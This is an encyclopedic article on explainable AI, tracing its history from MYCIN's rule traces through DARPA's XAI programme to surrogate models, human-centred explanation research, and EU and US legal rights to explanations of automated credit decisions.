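# Explainable AI: how the field arose and how one model is used to explain another

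## How explaining AI became a research field

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field concerned with explaining why an AI system made a particular decision. A doctor may want to know why a program suggests one infection and not another, and a bank customer why a program turned down a loan. The field draws on computer science, psychology and the study of how people use machines. It reached its present size only in the last decade, but the problem is older. In the 1970s, programmers were already writing systems that could explain their advice. This was much easier than explaining the systems that replaced them, because people had written down every step of the reasoning beforehand, while the later systems learned their own.

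A *model* is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a score or a photograph into the word "cat". Each item of the input is a *feature*, such as the applicant's income or a patch of the image. Engineers make a learned model by *training* it on examples with known answers, rather than by writing out its rules. Training adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those answers. In a *neural network*, the numbers are weights on the connections between layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a result to the next layer. A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers it computes while processing one input. A large network has billions of weights, and few of them individually stand for anything a person would recognise.

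Other learned models are hard to understand for different reasons. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes of examples in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions that a person can read, but it is hard to follow three hundred of them at once.

A model is a *black box* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An *inherently interpretable* model is simple enough to read directly. An explanation is *post hoc* if someone produces it after the model has finished training. It is *local* if it covers one decision and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The field's most characteristic idea is to use a second model or procedure, the *explainer*, to study the first,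 the *target model*, and describe it in a form that people can follow.

### Programs that printed their own rules

MYCIN, the best-known early case, needed no explainer of that kind. It was an expert system, a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge as rules. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules reads, in English, that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives that conclusion a strength of 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

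MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the program's builders, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code. At their weekly meetings, the group realized that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW, and by 1975 a user could trace the whole chain of reasoning by typing WHY repeatedly.

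*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a simple mechanism. Every rule was built from a set of 60 expressions, and each expression had an English template with blanks to fill, so the program could translate any rule into English, including newly added ones. During a consultation, the program also kept a history tree, which recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the reason for any failure.

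In one exchange, the program asks the physician whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It explains that three conditions of the relevant rule already hold and that, if the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule will provide evidence with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types HOW and the number of a condition, the program shows the rule that established it or, in the case of the stain, replies "You said so".

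The sentence on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program was using, so users had little reason to doubt that the explanation matched what the program did. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports a later survey of 200 physicians, in which good explanations came out as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

### Why a true trace could still disappoint

The traces proved inadequate when people tried to learn from them. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he works through a rule that forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule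 includes neither fact, because MYCIN could prescribe correctly without them. Physicians, too, very often could not justify rules they believed and followed when the group asked them to.

MYCIN's explanations also lacked a medical reason for the order of its questions. For example, it asked about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them.

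In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared a program whose code omits the reasons for its steps to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and recorded their questions. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which could be answered by translating its code. Others wanted a justification, such as why the dose should be reduced temporarily. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but the program could run without that medical knowledge in its code. Some did not understand the program's questions. For example, one subject could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but bad.

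Swartout's solution was an automatic programmer that built the advice program from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded each step. Explanation routines could then use this record to justify the program's advice. The confusion over terms remained unresolved. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, called the resulting explanations excellent but thought they were best suited to the engineers who build such systems.

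Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, made the increasingly common complaint that traces helped with debugging but had limited value for most users. Part of the difficulty was that traces were not adapted to the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, tried to address this with a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got a chain with one intermediate step, high blood calcium. A user at level 7 who asked about one link in the chain got an explanation that included bone-dissolving cells and a signalling molecule. The prototype could do this only because its builders had written the causal chain into the program and graded the complexity of each concept by hand.

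In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) made the more radical proposal that when a program's actual steps make a poor explanation, a separate process can build a better one afterwards. Once the expert system has solved the problem, this second process looks for a plausible path from the facts of the case to the conclusion, and it may draw on textbook knowledge that the system never used. Wick defended the approach by analogy with human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and rebuild the rest when asked. But people can get their own reasoning wrong when they rebuild it, and the second process can likewise give a path that the program didn't take. This was an early form of using one model to explain another, and the problem remains. The explanation can be clearer because it doesn't have to follow the program's steps, but that also means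 it isn't guaranteed to be true.

### A war game with two AI systems

The name "Explainable AI" was in use by 2004, for a system that involved no machine learning. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) gave that name to one component of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army. The player, as a captain with about 120 soldiers in urban combat, plans a mission, watches it unfold and then reviews it.

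One AI system controls the soldiers. When the player orders a platoon to clear a building, this system splits the job into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It then divides the assault into floors and the floors into rooms, and assigns each piece to a smaller unit. Players may find it hard to see how an individual soldier's actions follow from their original order. They could come to feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

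The separate Explainable AI logs shots, units and tasks, creating thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission, and uses this log during the review. It marks important events on a timeline. The player can also click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The system answers each question by filling in a sentence template, for example by saying that second platoon's mission is to clear the building and that this consists of two steps.

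Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed those answers, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. They also acknowledged a deeper limit, which was that players could not ask why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault. The soldiers' AI contained the order of the steps but no reason for it, which was the same problem as in the tetracycline example twenty years earlier. It is unknown whether the explanations helped anyone learn. An Army evaluation in 2003 asked soldiers about the game as a whole, and its results do not mention the explanations.

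Full Spectrum Command separates the system that acts from the system that explains, as most later work does. Explaining its soldiers' behavior was easier than explaining that of a trained network, which keeps no log in everyday words. People had written the soldiers' AI, so its log was in words that people already used, such as "platoon", "task" and "complete".

### The DARPA programme

Learned models spread because they performed well. In 2012 a neural network with many layers (a "deep" network) far outperformed its rivals in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs, and other fields soon adopted deep learning. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's advanced research agency, attributes the lack of explanations partly to this success. The older logical programs could produce a trace of their inferences,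 but they cost too much to build and failed in complex real-world situations. The methods that overtook them build their own internal representations, which are more effective but harder to explain.

When DARPA formulated its programme in 2015, research on explaining AI was already under way but largely unconnected. Some researchers were visualising the layers of image-recognition networks, while others were training models that consist of a short list of if-then rules. A smaller group had been extracting rules and decision trees from neural networks since the 1990s. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin would soon publish a system that explained any classifier by observing how its outputs changed with its inputs. European lawmakers were also becoming interested in automated decisions. DARPA surveyed researchers for a year before publishing its call for proposals on 10 August 2016.

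The next day the programme's manager presented it to prospective bidders. The slides, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), express the aim as questions a user might ask a machine: why did you do that, and why not something else? When do you succeed, and when do you fail? When can I trust you, and how do I correct an error? A local explanation could answer the first two questions. The others require knowing how the model behaves overall, including in cases it has not yet met.

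Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, similarly define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because the programme sought explanations that work for people, which involved psychology as much as software. MYCIN supports that choice, since users found its traces insufficient even though they were transparent.

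DARPA listed three strategies to illustrate the range of possible work. In one, *interpretable models*, the researcher avoids the black box by training a different kind of model from the start, such as a rule list or a model of causes and effects, so no explainer is needed.

In *model induction*, the researcher leaves the black box unchanged, feeds it inputs, records its outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can understand. The agency gave the system of Ribeiro and colleagues as its example. It also suggested that richer techniques, including story generation, might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is close to what Wick and Thompson had proposed for expert systems, and it carries the same risk.

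*Deep explanation* means changing deep learning, for instance through the choice of training data or the arrangement of layers, so that a network learns features that make sense to people. Under the same strategy, DARPA also suggested a different approach, which was to extend the technique behind existing photo-captioning networks and train a second deep network to generate explanations. Nobody would first have to work out what the original network's features meant.

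Two of the strategies therefore use a second model, but in very different ways. Under model induction, the second model is simple enough for people to read directly, so someone who doubts a small decision tree can check it line by line. Under deep explanation, the second model is another neural network, as opaque as its target, and people read only the sentences it writes. They need some outside test to check whether those sentences are true, however fluent they are.

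The agency funded all these approaches because it saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's slides chart this supposed trade-off, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. The explainability axis is labeled "notional", meaning that the chart is illustrative and not based on measurements.

Work began in May 2017. Gunning had expected eight to twelve development teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and Gunning and Aha count eleven. Each team had to produce an explainable model and an interface for presenting the explanations, for one or both of two military problems: an analyst sifting through masses of images and video, and an operator directing autonomous vehicles. In one project, a team led by the company Charles River Analytics searched the target network's internal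 representation for concepts that its users had named, such as objects in a scene. The team then systematically included or removed those concepts, recorded the effect on the output, and fitted a causal model to the results. Users received the findings as a narrative.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN forty years earlier, was on the team, as his *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* records. DARPA had asked the team for a computational model to predict which explanations work. That proved too hard, so the team produced descriptive models instead, which guided the programme's many user studies. The programme ended in 2021 without a universal method, but it had done much to turn scattered work into a field.

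### How large the field has become

The field has kept growing since. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a Web of Science search for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" found 934 publications from 2022, 1,274 from 2023 and 1,963 from 2024. These counts leave out work that uses only other terms, such as "interpretability".

Most of this work proposes new methods. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to sort papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and identified 617 on explainability from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% offered a new method, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Choosing between two methods is often hard because their inventors never agreed on what they were trying to achieve. Even fewer papers test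 explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the Scopus database and found that 0.7% of XAI papers had evidence from a human evaluation. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some studies, but the share would be small even if it were several times higher.

### The general form of the idea

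Here, *f* is the target model, *x* is an input, and *f*(*x*) is the output that somebody wants to understand. An explainer takes some information about *f* and returns an account of it.

In practice, explainers differ mainly in how much information they get about the target model. An explainer with access only to inputs and outputs can submit any input *x* and read the target's output *f*(*x*). This works on every kind of model, including one that a company keeps on its own servers, but it shows only what the target does, not how. An explainer that can also use the target's weights or activations has more information, but it needs the owner's cooperation and a way to interpret them.

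The explainer's own training matters just as much. A *surrogate* is a simple predictive model that a researcher trains to imitate the target, using the target's outputs as labels. A surrogate for a loan model learns whom the model approves, which may differ considerably from who repays. An explainer trained on human-written reasons learns what human reasons sound like, so the researcher still needs a way to connect those reasons to the target.

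The result may be a readable model, a sentence, or an *attribution*, which is a number for each feature that measures how much it contributed to the decision. It may also be a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed input that would have received a different decision. The main kinds of explainer combine these choices as follows.

| Explainer | What it receives | What it learns from | What it returns |
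|---|---|---|---|
| Readable surrogate for the whole model | Inputs and outputs | The target's outputs on many inputs | A decision tree or set of rules |
| Simple model around one decision | Inputs and outputs | The target's outputs on altered copies of one input | An attribution |
| Network that marks or alters the input | Inputs and outputs, often internals too | Changes in the target's output when parts of the input change | A highlighted or changed input |
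| Network that gives reasons in words | The input and the decision, sometimes internals | Usually, reasons that people wrote | Sentences |
| Language model that reads internal states | Activations | Activations paired with text | Answers in words |

### Four loan applicants

A very small target model is enough to show what these explainers can and cannot recover. Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no features: A, whether the applicant has a steady income, and B, whether the applicant has no missed payments. It scores each applicant and approves those who score above 0.6.

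| Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Declined |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Declined |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Declined |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Approved |

A steady income raises the score by 0.3 for someone who has missed payments and by 0.7 for someone who has not. A clean payment record is worth 0.1 without a steady income and 0.5 with one. A single formula reproduces all four scores:

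*f*(A, B) = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

The last term adds 0.4 only when both features are present, so it belongs to neither feature alone. Anyone who wants to give each feature a single number has to decide how to divide the 0.4 between them.

Local explanations of this model differ from one applicant to the next. The applicant with a steady income and missed payments scores 0.5 and would have been approved with a clean record. The applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record scores 0.2. A steady income alone would raise that score to 0.5 and a clean record alone would raise it to 0.3, neither of which is enough for approval.

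As a global explanation, "approve only applicants with both a steady income and no missed payments" matches the target on all four decisions. Its *fidelity*, the rate at which a surrogate agrees with its target over a stated set of inputs, is 100%. If the lender wants a shorter rule, "approve anyone with a steady income" and "approve anyone with no missed payments" each agree with the target on three of the four applicants. These two rules have equal fidelity, but customers would draw different conclusions from them about what counts.

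An explainer can match its target's outputs perfectly without showing how the target produces them. One lender's program might look up the four scores in a stored list, while another's computes them with the formula. Both programs give the same outputs, so no explainer that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean whether an explanation describes what drives the target's decision, and fidelity alone does not establish it.

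An explainer can try every possible applicant when a model has only two features. Thirty yes/no features make more than a billion combinations, and real models have far more features, many with a continuous range of values. The explainer then has to work from a sample, and the choice of sample affects the explanation.

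## What explanations are for

The lender in the example declined three of its four applicants, and several people could reasonably ask for an explanation. The applicant with a steady income and missed payments wants to know what led to the refusal. The engineer who trained the model wants to know whether it has learned something wrong. A loan officer who uses its scores wants to know when to overrule them, and a regulator wants to know whether the lender is obeying the law. They would all say that the model should be explainable, and DARPA's programme promised something to nearly all of them, but a single explanation is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

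### Five reasons to ask

| Aim | Who usually asks | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Developer | The explanation exposes an error, and fixing it improves decisions on new cases |
| Deciding when to rely on the system | Operator, such as a loan officer or doctor | The operator accepts the model's good decisions and overrules its bad ones |
| Learning about the world | Scientist | The explanation suggests a hypothesis that holds up when someone tests it |
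| Contesting a decision | Affected person | The person can spot a wrong fact or an improper reason and get the decision reviewed |
| Meeting a legal duty | Regulator or court | The explanation is accurate and contains what the law requires |

An explanation can expose a fault that accuracy scores don't show. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records, asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, those patients would have received less of it, and the prediction would no longer have been true. A developer needs an explanation that makes such a pattern visible, even if it takes days to study and only a specialist can follow it.

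An operator, such as a loan officer, has little time and mainly needs to know when to rely on the model. Lipton points out that trust in a model can depend on which cases it gets right, as well as how many. If it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, letting it make the decisions adds no mistakes. If it fails on cases that people find easy, it makes sense to keep a person supervising it. An explanation fails if it makes the loan officer more comfortable with the model without helping the officer catch its mistakes.

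Scientists use models to look for patterns in the world, and a correct explanation of a model can still mislead them. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems. An explanation of either model could accurately describe how it used vaccination, but the scientist would still need an experiment or other outside evidence to find out how vaccination affects the risk.

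According to Lipton, someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation with clear reasoning based on claims she could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if one of those claims is wrong. He found little published work on interpretability that dealt with contesting decisions.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant who scored 0.5, "We would have approved you with a clean payment record." This is true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing that one entry and running the model again. It also lets the applicant demand a correction if the missed payments belong to another person with the same name. The engineer learns very little from it, because it doesn't show how much less a clean record helps someone without a steady income, or whether the people the model approves go on to repay. The engineer can learn everything about the scoring from the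 model's formula, but most applicants would learn nothing from it. Neither explanation helps the loan officer much, because neither shows how often the model is wrong about people who score 0.5.

The aims of explanation can also conflict. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, a feature in American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. The scoring companies FICO and Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and suggest ways to improve them. Raising a score this way doesn't improve a borrower's ability to repay, so an explanation that helps applicants raise their scores can make the scores worse at predicting who will repay.

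### One word, several meanings

Lipton's main complaint was that researchers kept claiming their models were interpretable without saying what that meant. He found that their reasons for wanting interpretability had one thing in common. The usual test of a model only compares its predictions with the right answers, so people who also want an explanation must care about something the test leaves out. For example, an employer who uses a model to choose staff wants decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to score.

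He then distinguished transparency from post hoc explanation, which researchers were calling by the same name. Transparency means understanding how a model works, while a post hoc explanation gives useful information about the model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency can apply at different levels. A person may be able to work through the model's entire calculation in a reasonable time. Each part of the model may have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers patients with diastolic blood pressure above 150. Or mathematicians may be able to prove that the training procedure always arrives at a single solution.

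A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and its training is well understood. But nobody can work through one with many thousands of features, and if the features are complicated combinations of the raw data, the weights no longer have a plain meaning. Lipton concluded that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. This conflicts with DARPA's chart, which gave each type of model a fixed place on the scale of explainability.

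People offer only post hoc explanations of their own decisions. How someone decides may be quite separate from how they explain the decision, and Lipton saw a danger in building machines that copy this. University admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" and "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists, these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who train an explainer to satisfy its audience could unintentionally build one that does the same at a much larger scale.

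### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traced the demand for explanations to a similar gap, which they called incompleteness. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness involves. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Explanations let people see some effects of what they left out. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can calculate and allow for.

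Some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because long experience has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim give as examples programs that choose advertisements, sort post by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding.

Where people do need explanations, researchers have to test whether a given kind works, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of test. In an *application-grounded* test, real users do their real task. For the lender, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count the errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a comparison with explanations written by people, since a program's explanation may help and still be worse than a colleague's. These tests are slow and expensive, but they directly measure whether explanations help users do their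 work.

A *human-grounded* test uses a simpler task, which ordinary volunteers can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In another version, volunteers read an explanation and predict what the model will do with an input. This measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has seen the explanation can predict the target's behaviour on new inputs. (Lipton used the word slightly differently, for whether a person can work through the model itself.)

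A *functionally grounded* test involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and tries to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of test most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. They asked researchers to match the test to the claim, for example by testing a method with doctors if they claim it helps doctors. Few have followed this advice, given how rarely papers in the field report any test with people.

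Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested factors that might make two tasks need similar explanations, as hypotheses to test in experiments. One is how much time the user has, which could be seconds for a nurse at a bedside or days for a scientist. Another is the scope of the explanation, since someone looking for bias needs to know the model's general patterns, while a rejected applicant needs the reasons for one decision. A third is the user's expertise. A specialist may even prefer a larger and more complicated model if it confirms facts they already know.

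### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, fields that had studied explanation for much longer than AI had. Miller looked to them because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't understand it.

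Miller's most useful finding for the design of explainers is that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the *foil*. The same label can therefore need different explanations for different foils. His example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from a short list of features. In his table, flies and beetles both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no sting, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture as a fly and not a beetle, the answer is the number of eyes. If they ask why it wasn't labelled a bee, the number of eyes is irrelevant, because bees also have five, and the answer is that the animal has no sting and has two wings instead of four.

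This makes the explainer's job easier in one respect. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question asks only about the difference between two cases, so someone can answer it completely without knowing all the causes. But the job is harder when people leave the foil unstated, as they often do. If the applicant who scored 0.5 is comparing herself with someone the lender approved, the answer is her missed payments. If she is wondering why she scored higher than her brother, who has missed payments and no steady income, the answer is her income.

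Explanations are also *selected*. An event may have an enormous number of causes, and people pick one or two of them. An adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. Explanations are *social* too, in that the person explaining adapts to what the listener seems to know and expects further questions. Miller added that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. An applicant who hears that people like her often fail to repay will want to know why they do.

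Miller limited his survey mostly to everyday explanations of particular events, and the findings fit some of the five aims better than others. One or two causes serve an applicant well if they answer the question she had in mind. Selection is a hazard for an auditor looking for discrimination, because the explainer may have left out the feature that matters.

### Does the field need a single aim?

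Ten years after Lipton's complaint, *Position* (2026), which counted how seldom researchers define a good explanation, made a similar one. It argued that researchers should agree on what they are trying to achieve before they invent more methods.

One reply is that a field serving many people ought to have many aims. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton himself as treating interpretability as something people construct for their own purposes, rather than as access to an independent reality. If that is right, there should be about as many kinds of good explanation as there are purposes. Medicine has no single measure of a good drug either, since doctors reasonably judge painkillers and antibiotics by different results.

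The reply defends the field well, but not many of its individual papers. Researchers running a drug trial state the result they are looking for before it begins. Lipton likewise wrote that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and the variety of possible aims doesn't excuse a paper that proposes a method without saying whom it should help, or how. The purposes also overlap, because the developer, the applicant and the court all want true facts about the model, even if they want different ones.

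### The European dispute over a right to explanation

Legislators have had to choose among these aims, most famously in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

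Article 22 doesn't mention explanation. Recital 71 says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but it is part of the regulation's preamble and is not binding by itself. Articles 13, 14 and 15, which are binding, require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

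In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this amounted to much less than people were claiming. They distinguished between explaining how a system generally works and explaining a specific decision. A lender can tell an applicant before any decision which types of data its model considers, but it can normally explain how it weighed that applicant's data only after the model has produced a score. They read the GDPR as guaranteeing only the general explanation, through what they called a "right to be informed". An earlier draft had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and they took its absence from the binding text as deliberate.

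In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They wanted courts to ask what the information is for. At a minimum, it should enable people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different doubt. In the subtitle of a paper listed in *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Edwards, 2020), they described a right to an explanation as "not the remedy you are looking for".

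### What the Court of Justice requires

The EU's highest court considered this question in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment that the operator received had found that she could not afford the contract.

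An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. This largely settles the argument in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court's reasoning is close to theirs, since it held that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Even if the system is complex, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied"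 to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so the sentence about the clean payment record could qualify, but the lender's formula alone probably could not. The law therefore requires the company to give an intelligible account of the procedure, for which the decisive factors may be enough, but not to hand over the model. When one model is used to explain another, the words "actually applied" leave little room for a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the target model reached its result.

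The Court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally ruled out access in such cases, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, the Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies therefore can't easily avoid having to explain a score by saying that somebody else made the decision.

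### A second European right

The GDPR's right still applies only to solely automated decisions. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person or organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. It could therefore cover a loan officer's final decision made after looking at a model's score. Article 86 applies only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The trade association Leaseurope confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

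The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This requirement does not clearly cover how the model works inside, and an organisation might satisfy much of it by describing what its staff do with the score.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear how much effect it can have yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's requirements in July 2026 but did not change the date of Article 86. The postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. These rules will apply to credit scoring and the other uses in the same list only from 2 December 2027. A declined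 applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators who wanted to delay it would have said so. The lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The applicant might not know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them was also postponed.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

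Since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice* with the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or instructions for obtaining them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

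The law requires lenders to give only the decisive factors. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, which resembles the selection Miller describes.

To choose the principal reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant with other people, and the commentary allows more than one comparison. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two foils can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

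A notice can meet these requirements and still be a poor guide to what to do next. The applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record would correctly be given both problems as reasons, but the lender need not tell her that she has to fix both to be approved. If she found a steady job and applied again without a clean record, the lender would turn her down again.

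## Fitting one readable model to the whole of another

A *global surrogate* is a readable model that imitates the target on every kind of input, whereas some other surrogates imitate it only around a single case. To build one for the lender's model, a researcher runs the model on a set of applicants and records its decisions. The researcher then fits a decision tree, or some other readable model, to those decisions as though they were the right answers. Next, the researcher tests the surrogate on applicants that were not used to fit it and counts how often its decisions match the target's. If they match often enough, people read the surrogate to learn how the target behaves.

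### Measuring agreement

Researchers report fidelity as a percentage when the target sorts inputs into classes. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, each of the lender's two one-feature rules has 75% fidelity. So does "Decline everyone", which uses neither feature. A tree that uses both features has 100% fidelity.

These figures depend on who applies. Suppose that, out of 100 applicants, 30 have both a steady income and a clean record, 50 have only a steady income, 10 have only a clean record and 10 have neither.

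| Surrogate | Fidelity, four kinds equally common | Fidelity, the 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone with a steady income | 75% | 50% |
| Approve anyone with no missed payments | 75% | 90% |
| Decline everyone | 75% | 70% |
| Approve only applicants with both | 100% | 100% |

The lender's model is the same in both columns. A researcher who tested only the second group might report that the lender bases its decisions on payment history, and cite 90% fidelity as support.

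When the target's output is a number, such as the lender's score, researchers often measure fidelity with R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and target) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the target's outputs and their average)

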